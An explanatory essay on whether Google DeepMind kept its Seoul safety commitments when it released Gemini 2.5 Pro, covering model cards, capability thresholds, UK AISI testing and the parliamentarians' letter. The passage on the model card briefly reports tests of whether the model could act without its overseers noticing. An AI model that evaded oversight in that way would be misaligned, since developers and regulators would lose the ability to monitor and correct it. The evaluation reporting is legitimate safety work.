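# Frontier AI models released without timely safety reports, and the dispute over the Seoul commitments

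## What companies promised in Seoul and what a safety report contains

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments. They promised to assess their most capable models for severe risks and to be open about how they did so. The following year, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report, OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one. In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, of breaking its commitments. The company told TIME that it was keeping them. The signatories left much of the text undefined, so both sides can find support in it.

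### Safety reports

A safety report is a developer's published account of how it tested a model for harm and what it found. Companies call it a model card, a system card or a technical report; Nolan and Kahn (2025) treat the first two names as interchangeable in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The reports vary considerably in substance. For example, according to TIME, Google first published an eight-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a brief section on safety tests, and later added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. In the later document, Google concluded that the model showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

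That example includes most of what a safety report usually contains. Capability tests measure how well a model does ordinary work such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Companies also use the results to advertise their models, and Google had them ready when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, announcing that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to try to find out how much a model could help someone do serious harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the research non-profit METR, describes how developers may work with biologists to write questions about biological weapons and then compare the model's long answers with those of experts. Anthropic ran uplift trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, which measure how much a novice gains from having the model. It also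 examined how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. The findings tend to be matters of degree. OpenAI judged that two of its 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had reached its "medium" risk level because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. It found that versions of its later deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

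Such a finding means little unless the reader knows what the developer did about it, so a report should also describe safeguards: limits on who may use the model, changes to its behaviour, and security to stop thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It should also name the outsiders who tested the model, since otherwise readers have only the developer's assessment of its own work.

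### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety report is easiest to understand alongside the company's safety framework, a published policy that states in advance which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published one that September. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards.

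OpenAI has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans. Google DeepMind calls its equivalents "Critical Capability Levels". In the version of its framework that METR compared, they cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

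In a threshold assessment, a company runs tests and then uses judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because no score alone can show whether a novice has had "meaningful" help. The tests need to draw out everything the model can do, since a model that declines to discuss pathogens may still know a lot about them. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a promise to test for full capability. Outsiders can't tell from a framework whether the company followed it for the model they are using, so a safety report is meant to provide that information.

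### The UK AI Security Institute

Of the possible outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) matters most in this dispute. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading systems before and after launch, including how far they can assist cyber attacks and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. Developers use its findings to strengthen those safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

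UK AISI relies on companies to share their models voluntarily because it has no legal power to compel them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that it evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The arrangement has worked fairly well with some firms. In July 2026, Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in the British approach (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

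As a result, if a company does not mention UK AISI in a safety report, readers can't tell whether the institute tested the model before release, tested it only afterward, or never saw it.

### The summit and the signatories

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both wrongly placed it in February 2024 when covering the parliamentarians' letter. The UK government's official announcement from the first day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), confirms the May date.

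Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

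### The preamble and the promises of 2023

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial archive copy, has the full text, which consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions that serve as footnotes. In the first sentence, the signatories call the commitments voluntary and undertake to show how they have met them by publishing a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one.

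The preamble also lists "current best practices" that the companies commit to implement, including information sharing, cybersecurity and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its failures. The companies also promise there to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is the important item for this dispute. TIME and Nolan both described the signatories as having pledged to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, but that phrase applies only to what a model can do and what it is suitable for. The commitment to openness about risk assessment comes from paragraph VII, which has exceptions.

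The list's eight items follow, almost word for word, the eight headings of the voluntary commitments that Google and other leading companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Under the sixth heading of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to publish reports for all new significant public releases within scope. These reports were to include the companies' safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. Three months later, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* called for transparency reports on "all new significant releases" of advanced systems, with much the same contents. Google also committed to follow that code, according to Nolan and Kahn.

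Both 2023 documents explicitly call for one report per major release. The Seoul signatories kept the White House heading but left out the paragraph beneath it. A company could argue that it promised in Seoul only what is written there, which is to report capabilities in some form at some time. But "current best practices" must refer to practices that existed outside the text, and in May 2024 the obvious place to look for them was the promises many of the same companies had made the year before. For a company that had accepted all three documents, it seems more natural to read the Seoul commitment as including a report for each major release.

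The older White House commitments are also narrower. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a model that only matched the best existing ones would not be covered.

### Which models count as frontier

The Seoul signatories set a lower threshold. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that are highly capable, can handle many different kinds of task, and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They add that every reference to a model in the commitments means only a frontier model, so neither the eight paragraphs nor the best practices apply to anything below the threshold.

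The definition therefore matters a lot, and it is relative. A model might qualify in spring but not in autumn, when competitors have overtaken it. The signatories set no qualifying test score or amount of computing power. They also did not specify whether a model has to match the leaders overall or in one important ability, or who decides. In practice each company classifies its own models, as OpenAI did when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model".

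### The numbered paragraphs

In paragraph I the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They also promise to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate". The promise to assess risks before deployment has no such qualification, and it is probably the firmest promise about individual models in the document.

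The commitments use weaker language for outside testing. Companies "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and the examples listed are evaluations by independent evaluators, the company's home government, and other bodies that government considers suitable. A company that never commissioned an outside test would have a decent argument that it had complied. The commitments do not name UK AISI. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Google's is the US government, even though DeepMind is based in London.

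Under paragraph II, each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and assess whether its models have crossed them or are getting close. The company picks the thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors". It can base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, so long as it is possible to check for a breach. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, but the other three companies, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, have not necessarily broken paragraph II by omitting them.

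After a paragraph on identifying safeguards, the companies turn in paragraph IV to what happens when a model reaches a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the line. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can achieve that. The UK government put this promise near the top of its announcement. Outsiders can hardly verify it without seeing the threshold assessment, and so a good deal depends on the transparency provisions. (Paragraphs V and VI are about continued investment, and about assigning staff and responsibilities inside the company.)

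Under paragraph VII, companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning paragraphs I to VI. Paragraph I includes an assessment of every frontier model before deployment, so paragraph VII seems to require at least some public account of each assessment. A company could answer that publishing its framework and describing its practice in general terms is transparent enough. The wording does not rule this out, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke at the time of transparency and accountability from the companies "on their plans to develop safe AI". But paragraph VII would then add little to the framework the companies had already promised in the preamble.

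The commitments let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads the commercial exception as requiring a company to weigh how sensitive the information is against how much the public would gain from it, rather than simply declare it confidential. Belfield is writing about disclosures before training starts, but the clause is the same. The weakness of this test is that the company does the weighing. Information that is unsuitable for the public should still go to trusted actors, including the home government, "as appropriate". Belfield suggests, for example, that a company might tell the public that its security is good enough to meet the commitments and give the government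 the details. Neither exception mentions delaying publication.

In paragraph VIII the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. The words "if at all" mean that a company may involve nobody, but it would still have to say so. Unlike paragraph VII, paragraph VIII has no exception for commercial secrets. The parliamentarians cite paragraph VIII by number in the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI UK published. The companies did not specify whether they must give this explanation for each model or whether a general description of their dealings with outside testers would be enough.

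### What the signatories left out

The document sets a deadline only for safety frameworks. Companies gave no date by which they would report on a particular model, and the terms "model card", "system card" and "safety report" do not appear. The White House and Hiroshima texts both tie reports to releases, but neither specifies a day.

The signatories also never defined deployment, although they defined frontier AI and home governments and explained what a threshold can consist of. Deployment determines when the assessment in paragraph I is due. If a company offers a model to the public as "experimental" or a "preview" to show that it considers the model unfinished, the text does not make clear whether the company has deployed it.

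The commitments also set no rule for updated models. Assessment "across the AI lifecycle" suggests that a company should reassess a model when it changes it substantially, but the signatories did not say how large a change has to be. A company that revises its own methods, however, has to publish the revision and its reasons.

No outside body is responsible for enforcing the commitments, whether by receiving reports, ruling on complaints or penalising companies that fall short. The UK government keeps the official page and classes it as "Guidance", and the accountability arrangements in paragraph VI are internal to each company. That leaves publicity as the only means of holding companies to the commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, which is roughly how the parliamentarians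 used them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the same government announcement, but added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

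## The case that Google DeepMind broke its promises

The case against Google DeepMind is mostly about timing. The company released its best model, made it available to everyone within days, and published its safety results in instalments over the next three months. When reporters asked whether the British or American government had tested the model, Google did not answer. Its silence about government testing is probably a clearer breach of its Seoul commitments than the delay, which critics emphasized.

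### A release with no report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's "most intelligent AI model". By Google's figures, it scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields, while the best competitor in the comparison scored 14.0%. It also led LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, "by a significant margin". It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a well-known software engineering test, but it is hard to see how a model with these results could fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI. The announcement included a detailed table of benchmark scores but did not mention safety tests.

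At first only developers and paying subscribers could use the model. By 28 March Google was offering it to all users of Workspace, its office software, with the Gemini app (Google, 2025). The next day it opened the model to all Gemini users, including free users. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

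Google then started charging for heavier use. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced that the model was moving into "public preview" for developers, with a paid tier. SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) dates the move to 4 April. Developers, who had been limited to 25 requests a day, could now send up to 2,000 a minute, with no daily maximum.

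The preview began on 4 April, twelve days before Google published its first model card, and this gap helps the critics' case. PauseAI, the campaign group that later organised the parliamentarians' letter, wrongly dates the preview to 16 April, the day the card came out, in its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The day before the preview began, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the model had no card because it was an experimental release, and that one would follow at production launch. But Kavukcuoglu had already described the coming paid tier as being for "scaled production use". Even if the experimental label excuses the lack of a card in March, it does not explain the lack of one during those twelve days in April.

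Google also used the "experimental" and "preview" labels for the same model. It ran the "preview" benchmarks in its first card on the experimental version of 25 March. In a May footnote, it renamed the model it had been calling Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview to Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25). Consumers saw the "experimental" label for longer than developers did. The Gemini app kept it until 8 May, almost six weeks after Google had offered the model to everyone, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025).

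(PauseAI makes a smaller slip in the other direction. It writes that anyone could use the model free from 25 March, which was true of the consumer app only from 29 March. Google had published no safety report by either date.)

### The April model cards

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It is eight pages long, including the cover, and much of it covers training data, hardware and benchmarks. The safety results are mainly five automated scores, each given as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text conversations fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google described the main safety limitations as "over-refusals and tone", meaning that the model sometimes declined harmless requests and could sound preachy when it did.

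The card had much less about severe risks. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the evaluations it used but gave no results, and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card described evaluators from outside the team that built the model, but they were still Google's own. It did not mention any testers from outside the company.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had already criticised Google for the missing report. When the card came out, he called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Bankston saw two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April.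 It might instead have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until it had released the model to all its users. The second explanation fits poorly with the events of 29 March, unless Google counted only a finished version as a release.

Google published the results on 28 April, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. The 9 May edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gives results for both the March model and the newer one.

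The most important results concern hacking. Google gave the model "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Google also built a broader benchmark around four skills that real attackers need: gathering information about a target, writing tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden. Google considered the easy challenges suitable for a college student, the medium ones for a graduate student, and the hard ones for an experienced professional.

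| Challenges the March model solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Broader benchmark | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google concluded that the model had not reached either of its critical levels for cybersecurity, since it still failed most of the hard challenges, which are closest to real attacks. But it had passed the "alert threshold" for Cyber Uplift Level 1, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. A model reaches Level 1 when it could help attackers enough to cut the cost of a high-impact cyber attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought it possible that revisions "in the next few months" could produce such a model, so it planned to test models more often and had sped up its work on safeguards.

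These results show what the public was missing, though they do not suggest that the release was dangerous. The model had been available for 34 days, and open to everyone for 30 of them, before Google disclosed that it had set off an internal warning about cyber attacks. The first card described the model's main safety problems as excessive caution and a preachy tone.

In the other areas the model set off no warning. It gave more detailed and accurate answers than earlier Gemini models to questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google accepted that this might lower some barriers for people with few resources, but found that the model could not consistently get them past the hardest steps. It did fairly badly on tests of whether it could understand its own situation and act without its overseers noticing, solving two of eleven challenges of the first kind and two of five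 of the second. (Google updated those two figures in May, after improving the tests.)

The longer card was also the first document on the model in which Google mentioned outside testers. In the part about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google wrote that it tested both internally and through "third party external testers", and that it was reporting only the internal results. The omission matters most for chemistry, because Google ran multiple-choice questions itself but did not have experts assess the model's longer answers about chemical risks. It pointed out that the external testers covered chemistry, but readers had to trust unpublished findings from testers Google did not name.

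A fuller technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family followed in June. In it, Google repeated that the model had reached none of the critical levels, and included a section on safety testing by independent groups. According to PauseAI, no report up to then, including this one, named the external testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

### The protest in June

Bankston criticised Google as a policy specialist, while PauseAI turned the complaint into a public campaign. Beyond punctual safety reports, the group ultimately wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe. On 30 June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London, where members staged a mock trial of the company. PauseAI expected more than 100 people and described the protest as its biggest so far. Loubser recalled in *Stark warning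 from protesters calling for AI pause* that two PauseAI activists had protested by themselves in the same part of London two years earlier.

Some of the protesters came because they feared human extinction, but their formal request was only that Google keep the promises it had already made and publish timely reports on its testing before deployment. PauseAI acknowledged that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that if companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to those commitments later, when competition is fiercer and the systems are more dangerous. This argument is reasonable, and accepting it does not require agreeing with PauseAI about extinction or a moratorium.

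PauseAI was not always accurate about what Google had promised. It claimed in its event listing, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". On its website, under the same title, it wrote more accurately that Google had promised only to consider such evaluations "as appropriate". The difference matters because releasing a model without outside testing would be a plain breach under the first wording.

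### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI volunteers also emailed their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK published the letter on 29 August 2025, after sharing it exclusively with TIME. It had 60 signatories at the time, and the group later listed 63.

Fourteen of the 63 are members of the House of Commons, and 22 sit in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 belong to the devolved legislatures: ten to the Scottish Parliament, ten to the Northern Ireland Assembly and seven to the Welsh Senedd. They come from more than ten parties, and four civil society organisations also supported the letter. The best-known names include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The group is unusually broad politically, but the 14 MPs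 are only about 2% of the Commons, and the letter does not commit the government or any party to anything.

The campaigners could have chosen other companies. By August xAI had released Grok 4 with no safety report, and OpenAI had been late with one for its deep research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations and had focused on Google because DeepMind was close by. That makes sense for a British campaign, but it doesn't show which company had behaved worst.

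The signatories compared Google's promises in Seoul on testing and transparency with its record. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report. A month later, they wrote, "only a minimal 'model card' appeared", without substantive detail about external evaluations. When journalists asked, the company would not confirm whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in the testing.

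That account is accurate about external evaluations but a little unfair about the rest. The minimal card came after three weeks. The version that came after a month was 17 pages long and gave detailed results on hacking and other dangerous capabilities. The signatories did not mention those results, or that Google had by then published a longer technical report.

They anticipated Google's main excuse, that the model was "experimental". They argued that this label does not release the company from its obligations, because once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, made the same point to TIME with the example of a carmaker that sells a vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The analogy is imperfect, since Google maintained that it had tested the model before releasing it,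 but it is right that the public bears the risk. Somebody who uses a model to plan an attack gets the same help whether its maker calls it experimental or finished.

The letter ends with three demands. Google should:

- define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use;
- publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models; and
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing, and exactly when they do it.

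PauseAI had made the same demands, word for word, before the protest in June, so the parliamentarians were endorsing an existing campaign. The demands also closely address the gaps in the Seoul text on deployment and deadlines, which makes them practical but slightly weakens the accusation. If Google had already clearly promised a report on the day of release, the signatories would not have needed to ask it for a timetable. The first two demands are easier to read as requests for a better promise than as attempts to enforce the old one. The third is different, because Google had already promised to explain how outsiders were involved.

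### The spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII

The letter's signatories write generally of a "failure to honour" the commitments, though they single out paragraph VIII. In its background paper, PauseAI more specifically accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII. The evidence for these two accusations is quite different, so they need separate treatment.

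Google promised in paragraph I of the Seoul commitments to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI complains that the first safety report came almost a month after the public got access and did not mention external testing. But a company can test a model on time and report the results late, so the delay alone does not show a breach of paragraph I. Because PauseAI does not establish that the tests were late, its complaint is fairly described as one about the "spirit" of the commitments.

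Google's own documents provide better evidence on the timing of the tests, although it is mixed. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had undergone pre-release testing, "including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The spokesperson did not mention the dangerous-capability tests, though "including" leaves room for them. In the first model card, Google listed them among the evaluations it "held prior to release". By the 9 May edition it had dropped the words "prior to release" from that passage and moved the dangerous-capability tests to their own section. There Google said that its tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. It then presented the results for Gemini 2.5 but did not say when it ran those tests.

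One could read this as an admission that Google relied on tests of the old model when it released the new one, and ran the full set afterwards. That would support Bankston's suspicion that the testing was unfinished. It would also be a serious matter under paragraph I, where the promise is to assess the model before deploying "that model". But Google may only have been describing how it plans its testing, and an editor may have cut three words for no particular reason. The documents do not settle the question, but Google could do so by publishing the dates.

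The accusation under paragraph VIII concerns what Google disclosed, so it can be judged without guessing what happened inside the company. In that paragraph, Google promised to explain the part that external actors, including governments, play in risk assessment. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to UK AISI or the US AI Safety Institute, Google did not address the question in its statement. The first card did not mention outsiders, and the longer one referred to unnamed testers. According to PauseAI, later reports still did not name the testers or disclose whether any government had taken part.

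This complaint is strong because the promise required so little. Google could have complied with a sentence or two naming the testers, or stating that no government had tested the model before release. It was also clear why people were asking. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate, so readers had some reason to assume that the institute had received this one too.

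"Explicitly" may still be too strong. In paragraph VIII, the companies did not promise to answer reporters and did not clearly promise an explanation for every model. Google could say that a reference to "third party external testers" is an explanation of a kind. It was a poor one in the April card, which mentioned that outsiders had been involved in one of the four risk areas but not who they were, when they worked or whether any belonged to a government. The June report's section on outside testing gave Google a better answer. But if PauseAI is right that this report also left out the role of governments, the explanation was still incomplete when the parliamentarians signed their letter, five months after the release.

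### What TIME established about UK AISI

Google gave its first real answer when TIME asked about the letter. A spokesperson confirmed that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and other outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google also said that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

This came out alongside the letter, so the signatories had not been able to use it. They had complained that Google would not disclose whether UK AISI was involved. With this information, they could have made the more serious complaint that the British government's testers had no chance to find a problem before the public got the model. Anything the institute discovered might have led Google to add safeguards later, but it could not have affected the decision to launch.

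Paragraph I calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so the late access is not a clear breach. TIME did not report when the other testers received the model, and some may have seen it before the launch. Still, Google was releasing what it called its most intelligent model and had worked with UK AISI before, so it is hard to see when pre-release testing by an expert government body would be appropriate if it was not in this case.

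The disclosure also strengthens the complaint under paragraph VIII. The answer was unflattering, and the public learned it only because a magazine asked. Silence about a good answer would have been easier to attribute to carelessness or a general policy of not discussing testers. This does not prove that Google was hiding the answer. But the Seoul signatories had promised to explain this kind of fact, and it would have been more useful in April, when people were deciding how far to trust the model, than it was in August.

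## Google's defence, tested clause by clause

Google never published a point-by-point answer to its critics, but it defended itself in a few statements to reporters between April and August 2025. It argued that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that outside experts had tested it too. Google has a better argument in the Seoul text, which sets no date for a safety report. That argument defends the delay fairly well, but it does little to excuse Google's silence about whether a government had tested the model.

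### What Google said

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave the best-known answer on 3 April. As TIME later recounted, she told TechCrunch that Google makes limited experimental releases to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. The model card would appear at that launch and describe safety tests Google had already run. A spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn much the same a day earlier, adding that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Neither Doshi nor the spokesperson gave a date for the tests or the report.

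Google explained its publication policy only in the first model card, on 16 April. It planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Under this policy, Google would publish the results that matter most for severe risks on a schedule independent of its model releases. When Kahn and Nolan reported on the card the next day, a spokesperson told them any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

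In August, on the day of the parliamentarians' letter, Google sent the same statement to TIME and to Nolan. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks" by UK AISI and other outside testers as part of their development, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". At the same time, Google named three of its private testers to TIME and acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model late.

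The statement fits awkwardly with the acknowledgement, because most readers would expect a check during development to happen before the public gets the model. Google might reply that it was still revising Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, so a test in April took place during development. This reply works only if the March release was not yet the real one, so the August defence depends on the "experimental" label as much as Doshi's did.

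### How much the "experimental" label excuses

The idea behind the label is sensible. A company learns things from a small trial that it can't learn in the laboratory, and it would be odd to demand a full safety report before a few dozen people try a prototype. In a transparency report of 22 April 2025, filed under the OECD's scheme for monitoring the G7 code of conduct, Google (2025) called gradual deployment "a critical risk mitigation". It said it tests a product internally, then releases it to trusted outside testers, and then opens it to "a small portion of our user base".

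Google did not publicly follow that sequence with Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time Doshi described experimental releases as limited, Google had already offered this one to hundreds of millions of people. Google capped how much each person could use the model, but that didn't limit who could use it, and someone with bad intentions needs only one account.

Google also departed from the rule Doshi had given. She tied the model card to the production launch, but Google published the first card, and then the dangerous-capability results, while still calling the model a preview. The model's unfinished status alone therefore can't explain the delay in March.

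The "experimental" label also answers less of the charge than either side tends to assume. Doshi used it to explain why there was no report. She did not claim that Google could skip the risk assessment for an experimental model, and she said that Google had done the tests. By tying the model card to the production launch, she also in effect conceded that a launch calls for a report, which the Seoul text never quite says.

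The label matters more for UK AISI. The institute had no chance to examine the model before deployment if the March release counts, but may have been in time if only a later version does. The size of the rollout makes the first reading much more convincing, at least from 29 March. Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also supports that reading. It says that the company runs its early-warning tests for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". That wording makes no exception for models Google calls experimental, and a release to the whole public is plainly external.

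### The missing deadline

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, made a stronger case for Google than Google had made for itself. Responding to the letter, he doubted that the company had necessarily broken any promise. He pointed out that the signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities publicly, but not to do so when they deployed them. He thought the same was true of the 2023 White House commitments. He acknowledged that Google might have broken paragraph I, depending on the facts and on what it means to "assess" a risk.

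The Seoul text supports him more than he claimed. The signatories set a deadline for their safety frameworks but not for safety reports, and a lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate.

Supporters of the letter answered that people understand a promise to report as a promise to report in time. Information about a model's risks is most useful when people are starting to use the model, and serves little purpose long afterwards. A company that meant something looser could have said so when it signed, for instance by promising results within two months of each release, or tests of its best model every four months regardless of what it released.

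This seems right to me about ordinary promises, and contract law is similar. When a contract names no date, courts generally expect the parties to perform within a reasonable time.

But Google did describe a looser policy in its April card, which mentioned "regular cadences" without saying how long the intervals would be. The card came three weeks after the release, when critics were already complaining. On this view, the dispute is about whether 22 days for a first card and 34 for the important results was reasonable. Even some of those who debated the letter with Stein-Perlman preferred a month's delay to rushed tests.

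A supporter of the letter referred Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's breakdown of the Seoul commitments and to the news that UK AISI had received the model late. He soon agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the commitments over Gemini 2.5, though he added that perhaps he just didn't care much about them. The evidence that changed his mind was largely about outside testing. He did not withdraw his point about dates, which remains valid.

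He also ranked Google no lower than third among AI companies for publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind. That is a fair complaint about the campaign's choice of target, but it is irrelevant to whether Google kept its word.

### The verdict on each clause

| Clause | What the words require | What Google did | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Publicly report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; no date | Published benchmark scores at launch, and a card covering limitations 22 days later | Unsupported |
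| Paragraph I | Assess risks before deployment; consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Said it had tested before release, without giving dates; gave UK AISI the model afterwards | Unsupported for its own tests; arguable for outside ones |
| Paragraph VII | Be publicly transparent about carrying out I to VI, with two exceptions; no date | Published dangerous-capability results 34 days after release | Arguable |
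| Paragraph VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess risks | Described its general practice in April; confirmed UK AISI's role only in August | Arguable, and close to clear |

The preamble is the weakest basis for criticising Google, although the press quoted it most. Much of its promise concerns what a model can do, which Google published on the first day. Google published the limitations late, but nothing in the wording makes a 22-day delay a breach.

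"Unsupported" under paragraph I means that the public evidence doesn't establish a breach, but this finding doesn't clear Google. The changed wording of the May model card leaves room for suspicion about when the company ran its dangerous-capability tests, and only the test dates would remove it. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, companies undertake only to consider the results of outside testing as appropriate. That wording gives UK AISI no special claim on Google, since it counts only as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government considers suitable.

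One supporter of the letter went further and inferred that if UK AISI had no early access, probably no other outside tester did either. This is a guess, because Google named three other testers without disclosing when they received the model, and a company may have commercial reasons to give a private contractor access before a government. But Google could have ended the speculation by disclosing those dates.

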